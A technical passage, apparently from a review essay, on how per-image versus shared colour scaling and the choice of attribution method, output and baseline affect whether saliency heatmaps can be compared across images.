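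The paper also reports results for the tag Z but warns against using them to judge the scaling, because the network never reliably learned to recognise that letter. Instead, it classified any image without a C or a T as a zebra, whether or not a Z was there. The overlap was therefore practically zero under every scheme. Per-image rescaling gave a mean activation of only 0.0062 on images without a Z, presumably because most of those maps were zero everywhere and so had no variation to stretch.

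The experiment covers one network and two usable tags, and the table of averages includes no measure of spread. An artificial coloured square is also easier to separate from its surroundings than a tumour or a dog, so the exact ratios may not carry over to such targets. But the direction of the effect follows from the formula, and real images without the target would usually produce more weak responses for per-image scaling to stretch.

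### One grain with four divisors

The same problem arises with real images in the barley study by Tětková and colleagues, which deals with defects such as pink fusarium, a fungal infection, and skinning, the loss of part of the husk. An inspector who looks at heatmaps of many grains will naturally compare them. Tětková and colleagues point out that if the software scales each map separately, the largest value in each map gets the same shade and seems equally important, although the magnitudes "may differ drastically".

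They illustrate this by drawing one LRP map of a grain four times, dividing it by either the maximum or the 99th percentile, computed over either that map alone or the whole dataset. The four pictures separate two choices that people often make together: which statistic to divide by and which maps to compute it from.

Suppose one grain's map has a maximum of 2 and a 99th percentile of 0.5, and a second grain's map has the same pattern, with every value ten times smaller. Suppose also that the maximum over the whole dataset is 20 and the 99th percentile is 1. The table shows the same pixel in both grains.

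| Divisor | First grain, attribution 0.4 | Second grain, attribution 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Own maximum | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Dataset maximum | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Own 99th percentile | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Dataset 99th percentile | 0.4 | 0.04 |

Scaling each map by its own 99th percentile instead of its maximum makes both grains more colourful, but they still look identical, so clipping alone doesn't solve the comparison problem. Scaling by the dataset maximum preserves the difference between the grains but leaves both almost white, because one extreme pixel somewhere in the dataset sets the scale. With the dataset's 99th percentile, the first grain has visible colour and the second is clearly fainter.

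Tětková and colleagues recommend this last divisor. Their four pictures show what the arithmetic does to one map, but they don't test whether inspectors judge grains more accurately with this divisor.

### Two classes in one photograph

A separate scale can also mislead when someone compares two maps of the same photograph. *Making Image Explanations Human-Centric*, a blog post by Fiddler AI, which sells tools for monitoring and explaining models, uses a picture of an eagle and a magpie. A trained Swin Transformer, an image network from Microsoft, gives "eagle" a probability above 90 per cent and "magpie" less than 1 per cent. Fiddler AI computed an Integrated Gradients map for each class, using a grey image as the baseline, and then did the same for two copies of the network with random parameters.

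The eagle map and the magpie map of a randomised network looked alike when each was scaled to its own minimum and maximum. Differences appeared once both were scaled to the lower of the two minima and the higher of the two maxima. In the first randomised network, for example, the outlines of the eagle heads were visible in the eagle map but not in the magpie map. Fiddler AI describes the same trend for the trained network, where the shared scale made it easier to see which regions mattered for which class.

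Some of the change may come from a shift in the zero point. The post uses a colour map with white at zero, but if the software applies min-max rescaling literally, zero gets the same colour in both maps only if the maps share a scale. The post doesn't separate the effect of this shift from the effect of the range.

Fiddler AI also added up the raw attributions inside hand-drawn boxes around the two birds. In the first randomised network, the sums were negligible for both classes. In the trained network, they were comparatively large, and each bird's region counted against the other bird's class. The shared scales couldn't show this difference because each covered only the two maps from one network. A viewer would need one scale for all the networks to see that the randomised network's attributions are tiny. The choice of scale also affects the results of research into how heatmaps behave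 when a network's parameters are randomised.

Joint scaling can use one minimum and one maximum for all the maps, even with ten classes. This avoids the drawback described in the post, that with more than two classes a user would have to look at every pair (45 pairs for ten classes).

This qualitative example comes from a company and uses one image, and the people who made the example judged the result by eye. Fiddler AI says that other eagle and magpie images gave similar results but doesn't count or score them. It also recommends telling viewers how the normalisation works and giving them the minimum, maximum and sum of the attributions, which is sound advice regardless of how convincing the example is.

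### What happens to readers

All of this assumes that people read red as "strong evidence" and act on it. In the most relevant experiment, *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019) asked ten ophthalmologists to grade diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease caused by diabetes. The doctors graded 1,796 retinal photographs from 1,612 patients on a five-grade scale. They read the images without help, with a histogram of a network's predicted grades, or with both the histogram and a heatmap made with Integrated Gradients.

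The histogram on its own improved accuracy (P < 0.001). With the heatmap added, accuracy improved for patients who had the disease (P < 0.001) but fell for patients who didn't (P = 0.006). The absence of disease is the lowest grade, so any wrong grade for a healthy eye is too high. One would expect this mistake if doctors took coloured patches on a healthy retina for signs of disease.

The drop mostly didn't come from doctors grading healthy patients as serious cases. For disease that was moderate or worse, the doctors' average specificity, the share of patients below that level whom they correctly placed below it, was 96.6 per cent without help, 96.1 per cent with grades only and 95.5 per cent with grades and heatmaps. Sayres and colleagues don't consider this decrease comparable to the gain in sensitivity, which rose from 79.4 per cent without help to 87.5 per cent with grades only and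 88.7 per cent with grades and heatmaps. Many of the additional errors may therefore have been small, such as "mild" instead of "none".

The study doesn't show that the colour scale caused these errors, because its three conditions varied whether doctors saw a heatmap but not how the heatmap was scaled. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models*, their own account of the work, Sayres and Krause (2018) say the heatmaps highlight the regions that most strongly drove the network's predictions, but they don't mention a scale.

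In *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* (2019), Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues, including Sayres and Taly, drew an Integrated Gradients map for the same disease. They raised all attributions below the 30th percentile to the 30th-percentile value and lowered all those above the 95th percentile to the 95th-percentile value. If the percentiles come from each image's own map, about 5 per cent of the pixels get the top colour in every image, whether the eye is healthy or diseased. The 2019 trial may or may not have used this rule.

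The fall in accuracy has other possible explanations. Any mark on a healthy retina, even a faint one, might make a doctor look for a lesion there. The heatmap might also explain the prediction "no disease", in which case the colours mark evidence of health and a doctor who expects lesions would mistake them for signs of disease. The histogram makes the scaling explanation a little less likely, because it showed the doctors how strongly the network favoured each grade, which is roughly the information that a separately scaled heatmap lacks. Showing doctors the same maps of the same healthy eyes on separate and shared scales could settle the matter.

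### Confident and borderline predictions

Medical papers often show heatmaps for confident predictions beside heatmaps for doubtful ones. Gu, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) do this in *Optimised Deep Learning for Gastrointestinal Polyp Classification* for five networks that sort endoscopy images into five classes, including polyps, ulcerative colitis and normal tissue. For each network, they chose twelve images to cover correct predictions with high and low confidence, false positives, false negatives, and borderline cases with a confidence between 0.4 and 0.6.

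They give the Grad-CAM formula and say they enlarged the maps to the size of the image, coloured them with the Jet colour map and laid them over the photograph at 50 per cent opacity, but they don't state how they scaled the intensities. They must have rescaled them somehow, because a colour map needs a bounded range. If they used the usual default of a separate range for each map, red stands for different amounts of evidence in a borderline case and a confident one. The figure's legend, which equates red and yellow with high attention and blue with low attention, then holds only within each picture.

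Locations can be compared under either kind of scale, because the strongest region of a map stays in the same position whatever the divisor. This applies to the report by Gu and colleagues that the colours concentrate on stained tissue in both correct predictions and errors. It also applies to their remark that confident, correct predictions show tight localisation on lesion boundaries, as long as the remark refers to the shape of the highlighted area.

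Gu and colleagues' two numerical measures also describe the map's shape. The first is entropy, which is lower when the attributions are concentrated in fewer pixels, and the second is the share of the total attribution in the strongest 10 per cent of pixels. For the vision transformer they tested, correct predictions had an entropy of 0.850 and a share of 0.709, while errors had an entropy of 0.840 and a share of 0.731. They conclude that the network's errors don't come from misplaced or diffuse attention.

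Both measures depend on each pixel's share of the total, so multiplying a map by a constant leaves them unchanged. The strongest pixel has 57 per cent of the total in both (0, 2, 4, 8) and (0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08). Min-max rescaling also subtracts the minimum, which changes the shares unless the minimum is zero, as it often is in Grad-CAM maps. The conclusion about focus therefore doesn't depend on the unstated scale, but it can't extend to strength. The map for a borderline prediction could be a hundred times weaker than the map for a confident one and have the same entropy and concentration.

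Li and colleagues argue that a viewer can't tell from separately scaled heatmaps alone whether a network's confidence is high or low. They show examples from an MRI classifier and from ImageNet in which the maps don't match the network's confidence. They add that the lack of a common scale limits the use of these maps for graded questions, such as how severe a disease is.

### The case for a separate scale

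The defence of per-image rescaling is that many viewers only want to know where something is in an image, and a separate scale shows this well. It preserves the pattern within the map and spreads it over the full range of colours. The scores for the tagged images in *Visual-TCAV* support this. When the target was present, scaling by each image's own minimum and maximum located it about as well as the best fixed bounds did.

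A separate scale can also reveal structure that a shared one would leave dark. Sundararajan and colleagues rank the pixels in a photograph of a fireboat by attribution and count down from the strongest until they reach 75 per cent of the total. The last pixel counted is about 25 times weaker than the strongest, so it appears at about level 10 of 255, too dark to see. Clipping at the 99th percentile raises it to about level 50. Without clipping, a scale taken from another photograph with a maximum ten times higher would reduce the same pixel to level 1.

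In medicine, those weak pixels can matter. In a retina with severe disease, the unclipped heatmap left out many small haemorrhages and microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels) that the clipped version showed, particularly in the lower right of the image. Two ophthalmologists compared the heatmaps and preferred the clipped one, because the other missed or barely highlighted the features that mattered most for the diagnosis. Two opinions on one image are thin evidence, and neither version used a scale shared with other patients. The example supports making weak attributions visible in an eye that is known to be diseased, but it doesn't show how clipping affects the heatmap of a healthy eye. Accuracy fell for healthy eyes in the trial by Sayres and colleagues.

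An author can also draw the maps twice, once on each kind of scale. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) does this for occlusion-style methods, which can credit irrelevant regions that are visible at the same time as relevant ones. One set gives each map a relative scale, with its own minimum and maximum, to show the pattern inside it. The study compares the maps with one another using a second set, drawn on a common, absolute scale.

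The defence is weakest when the viewer doesn't yet know whether the target is in the image. Asking where the tumour is assumes there is one, and a separately scaled heatmap will nearly always highlight some region even if there isn't. In screening, where most patients are healthy, a doctor first needs to know whether there is anything to find, and a separate scale removes the difference in strength between images that could help to answer that.

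## When do attribution values mean the same thing in different images?

A shared colour scale is informative only if equal attributions mean the same thing in every image. Dividing two heatmaps by the same constant doesn't make them comparable if 0.02 stands for strong evidence in one photograph and weak evidence in the other. Tětková and colleagues assume that magnitudes from one method can be compared across images. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, call this assumption global comparability. They think it probably holds only to some extent, because scores varied widely in their earlier experiments.

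Those experiments used small artificial datasets in which logical rules determine the class, so the researchers knew which inputs were irrelevant. Many methods gave the irrelevant inputs scores that were above zero or varied strongly. With photographs, we rarely know which inputs are irrelevant, so it is best to start with what each method computes and in what unit.

### The unit of a raw value

The table assumes that the method explains a logit.

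| Method | What one raw value measures | Unit | What has to match between images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in the logit per small change in a pixel | Logits per unit of pixel intensity | Pixel encoding |
| Integrated Gradients | A pixel's share of the change from baseline to image | Logits | Baseline |
| LRP | The share of the output score that reaches a pixel | Logits | Propagation rule and starting value |
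| Grad-CAM | Average gradient times activation | Logits, but the sum equals the logit only in special cases | Layer and grid size |
| Occlusion | Drop in the logit when a tile is covered | Logits per tile | Tile size and filling |

A gradient measures sensitivity, which can differ a lot from contribution. Suppose the logit rises by 10 per unit of a pixel's brightness until the brightness reaches 0.3, and then stays flat. In an image where the pixel is at 0.2, the gradient is 10 and the pixel adds 2 to the logit compared with black. In an image where it is at 0.8, the gradient is 0, although the pixel adds 3. On a shared scale, the gradient heatmap is bright at this pixel in the first image and dark in the second. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives the pixel's contributions, 2 in the first image and 3 in the second.

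The unit of a gradient also depends on the pixel encoding. Gradients for brightness values from 0 to 255 are 255 times smaller than gradients for values from 0 to 1. This doesn't affect comparisons between images that use the same encoding, but some software first divides each image by its own standard deviation, so one unit of intensity represents a different change in brightness in each image.

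*Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) shows how much the two kinds of quantity can differ in real data. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, which multiplies each gradient by the input value, had correlations of at least 0.96 with each other. Plain gradients had negligible or negative correlations with both, down to −0.35 in one configuration.

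In LRP's basic rule, as Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, write it, an input $x_i$ with weight $w_i$ receives this share of the relevance $s$ that arrives at a unit:

$$s_i = \frac{w_i x_i}{\sum_k w_k x_k}\, s$$

The shares add up to $s$, but individual shares can be much larger than $s$. If two inputs contribute 0.6 and 0.4 to a unit with relevance 1, they receive those amounts as their shares. If they contribute 10 and −9, they receive 10 and −9, which also sum to 1 but produce far stronger colours. Starting with 1 instead of the logit makes every map sum to 1, which removes the differences in strength between images before any rescaling.

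The formulas for CAM and Grad-CAM in Cai (2025), *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, show when Grad-CAM values can be read in units of the logit. Many networks average each feature map over its positions just before the final layer. If Grad-CAM uses the feature maps at that point and its negative values are kept, its values add up to the logit, apart from a constant bias term. The corresponding CAM map has the same pattern, but on a 7 by 7 grid its values are 49 times larger. Per-image normalisation removes this factor, but a shared scale for CAM and Grad-CAM maps would make it look like a difference in evidence.

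At earlier layers, Grad-CAM's values are no longer linked to the logit because the method averages the gradients. For example, a feature map might have two positions, with activations of 0 and 4 and gradients of 1 and 0. The related method HiResCAM multiplies the activation by the gradient at each position, which gives 0 and 0. Grad-CAM first averages the gradients to 0.5 and then gives 0 and 2, so the second position gets colour although the logit doesn't respond to it. How much the averaging distorts the values depends on the image.

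Occlusion has the most direct unit. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) note in *Restricting the Flow* that with tiles of 8 by 8 pixels, each score is the drop in the logit per tile. A tile of 14 by 14 pixels covers about three times the area, so its scores aren't on the same scale. Even with the same tile size, redundancy can make scores differ between images. If either of two dogs is enough to keep the "dog" logit at 10, covering one of them changes nothing, so both look unimportant. In a photograph with only one dog, the same animal could get the full 10.

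### Why a confident prediction can look faint

The units in the table change if the method explains a probability instead of a logit. For a network with two classes, the sigmoid function turns the logit $z$ into a probability $p$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dz} = \frac{e^{-z}}{(1 + e^{-z})^2} = p(1-p)$$

By the chain rule, the gradient of the probability with respect to a pixel $x$ is

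$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$ and shrinks towards zero as the network becomes more certain. The last column of the table shows how bright a pixel with the same logit gradient would be in each image, on a shared grey scale whose maximum is set by the first image.

| Probability | Logit | Factor $p(1-p)$ | Grey level, 0–255 |
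|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 255 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.09 | 92 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.0099 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.001 | 1 |

The map for the prediction at 0.99 looks about 25 times fainter than the one for the prediction at 0.5, although the logit is equally sensitive to the pixel in both images. A viewer who reads faint colours as weak evidence would rank the two predictions in the wrong order. Per-image normalisation hides this problem because the factor is the same for every pixel in a map and cancels, so an analyst may notice it only after switching to a shared scale.

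With more than two classes, the softmax function takes the place of the sigmoid and turns all the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Cai works out what this does to Grad-CAM. Write $E_c^{\text{pre}}$ for the map of class $c$'s logit and $E_c^{\text{post}}$ for the map of its probability, both before the removal of negative values:

$$E_c^{\text{post}} = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k \left(E_c^{\text{pre}} - E_k^{\text{pre}}\right)$$

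The probabilities $p_k$ of the other classes become tiny when the network gives class $c$ a probability near 1, and the whole map fades with them. Cai's example is a photograph of an axolotl, which a ResNet-18 network recognises with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. The map of the logit highlights the animal, but the map of the probability doesn't. A separate scale would restore the second map in exact arithmetic, but 32-bit numbers can't distinguish such a probability from 1, and the small constant that many programs add to the divisor would be far larger than what is left.

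The subtraction in the formula also changes what the map shows. In a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog, the logit map for "tiger cat" highlights whatever raises that class's score, which includes the dog. The probability map subtracts the dog's map and leaves the cat, the part of the image that favours "tiger cat" over the alternatives.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, mostly favour taking gradients of probabilities rather than logits. Their main argument is that adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if that amount varies from image to image. Two trained networks can therefore give identical predictions but have very different logit gradients. Lerma and Lucas make an exception for Grad-CAM and other methods that suffer from vanishing gradients, which may do better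 with logits.

Their argument also matters for comparing images within one network. Suppose the logits for "cat" and "dog" are 10 and 9 in one photograph and 10 and 2 in another. If these are the only classes, the probability of "cat" is 0.73 in the first photograph and above 0.999 in the second. The two attribution maps for the "cat" logit could still have equal totals and equally strong colours.

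Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) make the same objection to CAM in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*. Adding a constant to every class's feature map leaves the network's predictions unchanged but changes the max-scaled CAM map. They point out that min-max rescaling removes the constant. Rescaling with a shared minimum and maximum also removes it if it is the same in every image. If the constant varied between images, the variation would remain on the shared scale and look like a difference in evidence.

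Lerma and Lucas suggest the logarithm of the probability as a third option, and in their tests with Grad-CAM it made almost no visible difference. The gradient of $\log p$ is the gradient of $p$ divided by $p$, which is constant within an image, so the heatmaps should match if each has its own scale. On a shared scale, the logarithm doubles the map at $p = 0.5$ and multiplies it by 100 at $p = 0.01$. Confident predictions still look faint, however. For two classes, the factor becomes $1 - p$, so a prediction at 0.99 looks 50 times fainter than one at 0.5, instead of 25 times.

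Cai proposes adding the logit and the logarithm of the probability. The resulting map can't fade to nothing, because the logit map is always part of it:

$$E_c^{\text{ReST}} = E_c^{\text{pre}} + \sum_{k \neq c} p_k \left(E_c^{\text{pre}} - E_k^{\text{pre}}\right)$$

This works well for a single image, but the weights still depend on confidence. If the other classes' maps are zero, the logit map is multiplied by $2 - p_c$, which is 1.5 at $p_c = 0.5$ and 1.01 at $p_c = 0.99$. On a shared scale, the confident prediction would look about a third fainter.

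When Integrated Gradients is applied to probabilities, as Lerma and Lucas recommend, the map of a confident prediction doesn't vanish, because the method collects gradients along the whole path, including the part where the probability is still changing. But differences between confident predictions shrink. From a baseline with a probability of 0.01, the attributions sum to 0.98 for an image at 0.99 and to 0.9899 for an image at 0.9999. For a two-class logit, the sums would be 9.2 and 13.8.

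For comparisons between images, the difference between two logits is probably the better output to explain. It equals the logarithm of the odds of one class against the other, so it doesn't change when every logit shifts by the same amount, and no factor of $p(1-p)$ shrinks its gradients. Its unit is also interpretable, because an increase of 0.69 doubles the odds. However, the analyst has to pick the second class and keep it fixed for the whole set.

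### What completeness does and does not fix

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how many pixels it is spread over. If an image raises the logit by 10 over the baseline and the gain is spread equally over 100 pixels, each gets 0.1. If another image has the same gain spread over 10,000 pixels, each gets 0.001. On a shared grey scale with 0.1 at the top, the pixels in the first image are white and those in the second are at level 2 or 3 of 255, which is almost black.

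The peak (the largest attribution), the total, and the density (the total divided by the number of pixels in the region) are easy to confuse, but they do not change together here. The bright pixel in the second row has an attribution of 5.05, and the other 99 have 0.05 each.

| Region | Pixels | Peak | Density | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small bird | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Small bird with one bright pixel | 100 | 5.05 | 0.1 | 10 |
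| Large bird | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 10 |
| Large dog | 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 20 |

The large dog contributes twice as much to its logit as the small bird does to its own, but looks 50 times fainter. The colours are accurate for single pixels and mislead only a viewer who reads a region's brightness as its total contribution.

Positive and negative attributions can also cancel in the total. A map with 100 in one region and −90 in another has the same total as a map with a single region of 10, so two maps with equal totals can have different colours even when their regions are the same size.

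*Feature salience* (2026) uses density to measure how much attribution falls on a watermark. Density is the mean absolute attribution per pixel inside the watermark, divided by the mean over the whole image of 128 by 128 pixels. A watermark with 5 per cent of the attribution on 1 per cent of the area scores 5. Density corrects for the watermark's size but ignores the map's overall scale, so multiplying the whole map by 100 leaves the score unchanged. It can therefore show that a network concentrates more on the watermark in one image than in another, but not that the watermark adds more to the output.

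A few extreme pixels can dominate an attribution total. Schulz and colleagues found this problem when they considered scoring attribution methods by the share of attribution inside a box around the object. Plain gradients scored best for ResNet-50 by that measure, a result they didn't trust. They instead counted how many of the highest-scored pixels fall inside the box.

Resolution affects attribution values in the same way as object size. If an image has twice the width and height, four pixels cover the area that one did before, so each pixel's value is about a quarter as large. Most classifiers avoid this by resizing all photographs to the same size, but a dog photographed from half the distance still covers four times as many pixels. Enlarging a finished map, by contrast, leaves the values roughly the same but increases their sum. Stretching a 7 by 7 map to 224 by 224 multiplies the sum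 by about 1,024, so anyone who needs the total should compute it before this step.

#### The baseline

Under completeness, an image's attributions sum to its output minus the output for its baseline. If all images have the same baseline, the difference between two totals equals the difference between the two outputs. Some methods instead use a blurred copy of each image as its baseline. Suppose one photograph has a logit of 10 and its blurred copy has 6, while a second photograph has a logit of 8 and its copy has 1. The totals are 4 and 7, so the photograph with the lower logit has the larger total. These totals correctly measure how much the sharp details add to each logit, but a viewer can't use them to determine which photograph the network scored higher.

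Even with a shared baseline, attributions may not be comparable between images. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so with a black baseline, every black pixel gets zero attribution. A black cat gets almost no attribution on its fur, while a white cat can get a lot. If both photographs raise the logit by 10, the attribution for the black cat has to go to other pixels, such as those in its eyes or the background.

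Kindermans and colleagues show how arbitrary the reference can be. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then built a second network for the same digits with values from −1 to 0. They changed only the first layer's biases, so the two networks had the same weights and made the same predictions. Their gradients were also the same, but gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gave different maps.

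Suppose the gradient at each pixel is 2. If black is encoded as 0 and white as 1, gradient times input gives a black pixel 0 and a white pixel 2. If black is −1 and white is 0, it gives them −2 and 0. For Integrated Gradients, a baseline of zeros is a black image in the first encoding and a white one in the second. Using the darkest value in the dataset as the baseline removed the difference. But when Kindermans and colleagues shifted the inputs by a chequered pattern instead of a constant, this baseline also failed, and the pattern appeared in the heatmap.

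*On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) found that the baseline can significantly change how well attributions separate important from unimportant features in tabular data too. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) treats both the baseline and visualisation as sources of misinterpretation.

### Information bottleneck attribution: a scale in bits

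Schulz and colleagues designed a method whose values have an absolute unit. Their information bottleneck attribution adds noise inside a trained network and measures how much information has to get through for the network to recognise the class. If $R$ is an activation in an intermediate layer, the method replaces it with a mixture:

$$Z = \lambda R + (1 - \lambda)\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_R, \sigma_R^2)$$

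The noise $\varepsilon$ has the mean and variance that this feature typically has. At $\lambda = 1$ the activation passes unchanged, and at $\lambda = 0$ only noise remains. The network's own parameters don't change. For each image, the software looks for the values of $\lambda$ that minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_I$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the classification error, $\mathcal{L}_I$ is the amount of information that passes, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that information is penalised. The search starts with almost no noise and takes ten steps, each on ten copies of the image with different noise.

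The information at each position is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the mixture and pure noise. For one activation that lies $u$ standard deviations from its mean, their definitions give

$$\text{bits} = \frac{1}{\ln 2}\left[-\ln(1-\lambda) + \frac{(1-\lambda)^2 + \lambda^2 u^2 - 1}{2}\right]$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is 0 bits, and at $\lambda = 0.5$ it is 0.46 bits for an activation at its mean and 1.18 bits for one two standard deviations from the mean. The method adds up the bits over all features at a position and enlarges the result to the size of the image. In a photograph of monkeys, the faces had up to 3 bits per pixel, and a tree had close to zero.

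The value is an upper bound because the calculation overstates the information by treating the activations as independent, which they usually aren't. Low values are therefore more trustworthy than high ones. If a region has zero bits and the network still recognises the class, the network doesn't need that region, although it may still use it when there is no added noise.

The condition that the network still recognises the class is essential. When Schulz and colleagues set $\beta$ very high, the noise removed all the information, the map became uniform, and the probability of the correct class fell to zero. A value near zero is also weaker evidence than an exact zero, because small values add up. Over the 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, 0.01 bits per pixel totals about 500 bits, while 10 bits are enough to single out one class among 1,000.

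Schulz and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, only their method produces scores with units, and that this allows quantitative comparisons between models, inputs and regions. The claim about units seems too strong, since Integrated Gradients and occlusion scores have the units of the model's output. Schulz and colleagues' scores, which are in bits, do have a fixed reference point that those methods lack, because the noise has the same mean and variance for every image. But the scores also depend on $\beta$ and on the layer, so they are comparable only if both stay fixed.

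Bits don't measure contribution to the logit, either. They have no sign, and after the search the network usually gives the class a probability close to 1, because the noise has removed the evidence against it. This can happen for both a borderline photograph and a clear one, so their maps show the information needed to reach that probability, not how certain the network was originally. If a photograph contains several objects of the same class, the search may discard some of them as redundant. The random noise also makes the maps vary slightly from run to run.

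The experiments support the method as a way to find important regions within an image. On ResNet-50, 62 per cent of the highest-scored pixels fell inside the object's bounding box, compared with 47 per cent for the best of the older methods. This result depends only on how the pixels rank within each image. The same is true of the other main test, which replaces image tiles in order of importance. Neither tests whether 2 bits in one photograph mean the same as 2 bits in another.

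A second version, the Readout Bottleneck, trains another network on the whole training set to predict the noise levels. It applies the same learned rule to every image, so it might suit comparisons between images better than a separate search for each one. But it was less accurate on most tests, and Schulz and colleagues generally recommend the separate search.

### CALM: a scale in probabilities

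Kim and colleagues took a different route with class activation latent mapping (CALM) and changed the network so that its attributions are probabilities. The network assumes that the cue for recognising an object is at one unknown position $z$ on a coarse grid. One branch estimates how likely the cue is to be at each position, and another estimates the class given that position. The product is the attribution, and the sum over all positions is the prediction:

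$$s_z = p(y, z \mid x) = p(y \mid x, z)\,p(z \mid x), \qquad p(y \mid x) = \sum_z s_z$$

For example, suppose four positions have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 of holding the cue, and the network would assign "dog" probabilities of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 if the cue were there. Multiplying each pair gives attributions of 0, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.36, which sum to 0.61, the probability of "dog". An attribution of 0.36 means that the network gives a 36 per cent chance that the cue is at this position and the class is "dog". This definition is the same in every image and needs no baseline.

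Applying CALM to an existing network requires changing its last layers and retraining it, so the map explains the retrained network, not the original. Kim and colleagues tested two training procedures. One directly maximises the probability of the correct class. The other, expectation-maximisation (EM), first estimates where the cue probably is and then trains the network on that estimate.

| Accuracy, per cent | Birds (CUB) | OpenImages | ImageNet |
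|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 70.6 | 72.1 | 74.5 |
| CALM, EM training | 71.8 | 70.1 | 70.4 |
| CALM, direct training | 59.6 | 70.9 | 70.6 |

Kim and colleagues tested the maps on 191 pairs of bird species that differ in at most three body parts, checking whether the difference between the two species' maps highlighted those parts. CALM with EM training had an average precision of 34.3 per cent, compared with 29.6 for CAM and 15.7 for Integrated Gradients. With direct training, CALM's precision was 27.3 per cent, lower than CAM's, so a clear probabilistic definition doesn't guarantee a better map.

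This test is relevant to comparability because it applies one threshold to the pixels of several images at once. A method can do badly by ranking pixels wrongly within an image or by giving values that are inconsistent between images. The CAM and gradient-based maps were normalised per image, whereas CALM's probabilities kept their original magnitudes. Part of CALM's lead may come from this difference, and running the older methods on a shared scale would show how much.

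CALM's values still depend on how many positions the probability is spread over. If the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and places the cue at a single position, that position gets 0.9, but if four positions are equally likely, each gets 0.225. The second map is fainter although the predicted probability is the same, and a finer grid would make it fainter still. The values are also never negative, so evidence against a class shows only after subtracting another class's map. And because the total can't exceed 1, predictions at 0.99 and 0.9999 look almost the same.

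### When a difference in colour is a difference in contribution

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that attributions have meaning only relative to the mathematical choices behind them, such as the reference and the path, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those choices. For images on a shared scale, the choices also have to be the same for every image. A difference in colour between two pixels is a difference in contribution under these conditions:

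- Both maps explain the same output of the same network, preferably a logit or a difference between two logits. Colours for probabilities mix contribution with confidence when the method uses gradients at the image itself.
- The method measures contribution in units of that output. Integrated Gradients does, relative to its baseline, and so does occlusion, relative to its filling. On a shared scale, plain gradients show differences in sensitivity.
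- The baseline or filling is the same, and it is a sensible stand-in for "nothing there" in both images. Black is a poor choice if some of the objects are black.
- The input size, the layer and the tile size are the same, and so is the way of combining the colour channels.
- Zero has the same colour in both maps, and neither pixel lies beyond a clipping bound.

Even when a method meets these conditions in theory, its zero may be unreliable. To address this, Schwenke and Atzmueller include an input they know is irrelevant and compare the other scores with its score. An analyst could similarly add a plain border to every photograph and check that the network ignores it. If the border's attributions differ between two images by as much as the objects' attributions do, the difference between the objects' attributions may be meaningless.

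The conditions make attributions comparable between single pixels. Suppose two chest X-rays meet all of them, each X-ray shows a shadow on the lung, and the brightest pixel in the shadow has an attribution of 0.04 in the first image and 0.02 in the second. The first pixel contributed twice as much as the second, but the second shadow could still have contributed more in total, because it may be four times as large. To compare the shadows, the analyst has to add up the attributions over each one.

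## How can one scale for the whole set mislead?

Even if an attribution of 0.02 means the same thing in every image, a shared scale can mislead, because one strong map can take up nearly the whole range of colours. For example, a set might contain 100 attribution maps with 10,000 pixels each. In 99 of them, 50 pixels have an attribution of 1, another 450 have 0.2 and the remaining 9,500 have 0.01. The last map has the same pattern, but every value is 50 times larger. Global max scaling divides every value by 50, so the strongest pixels in the other 99 maps reach only 2 per cent of the scale, or about level 5 of 255, which looks black.

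A black heatmap shows only that its attributions are small compared with the largest in the set. Someone who sees 99 black heatmaps beside a bright one may conclude that the network used nothing in those 99 images, when it may have classified all of them correctly because of what is in the dark pixels.

An experiment with geographical maps suggests that people judge how large a value is by where the scale ends. In *Choropleth maps can convey absolute magnitude* (2023), 100 participants looked at maps of four regions, coloured by invented pollution levels, and rated how urgently someone should deal with the pollution. The colours stayed the same, but the legend ended either at the largest value on the map or at twice that value. Participants rated the pollution as less urgent with the longer legend (p < 0.001), and including numbers on the legend made no significant difference. The pollution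 figures were in made-up units, so they meant as little to the participants as raw attributions do to most viewers. A legend that runs to 50 may therefore make an attribution of 1 seem negligible, even if the legend gives the raw values.

### Why weak maps turn black so often

A peak 50 times higher than the others is extreme, but attributions often have long tails, with a few values far larger than the rest. Sundararajan and colleagues measured this for Integrated Gradients and two other gradient-based methods. Without clipping, a viewer can see roughly the 500 strongest pixels in their fireboat photograph, and these hold only 7.7 per cent of the total attribution. Across 63 images, about 150,000 of a million pixels would have to be visible to show 80 per cent of the attribution.

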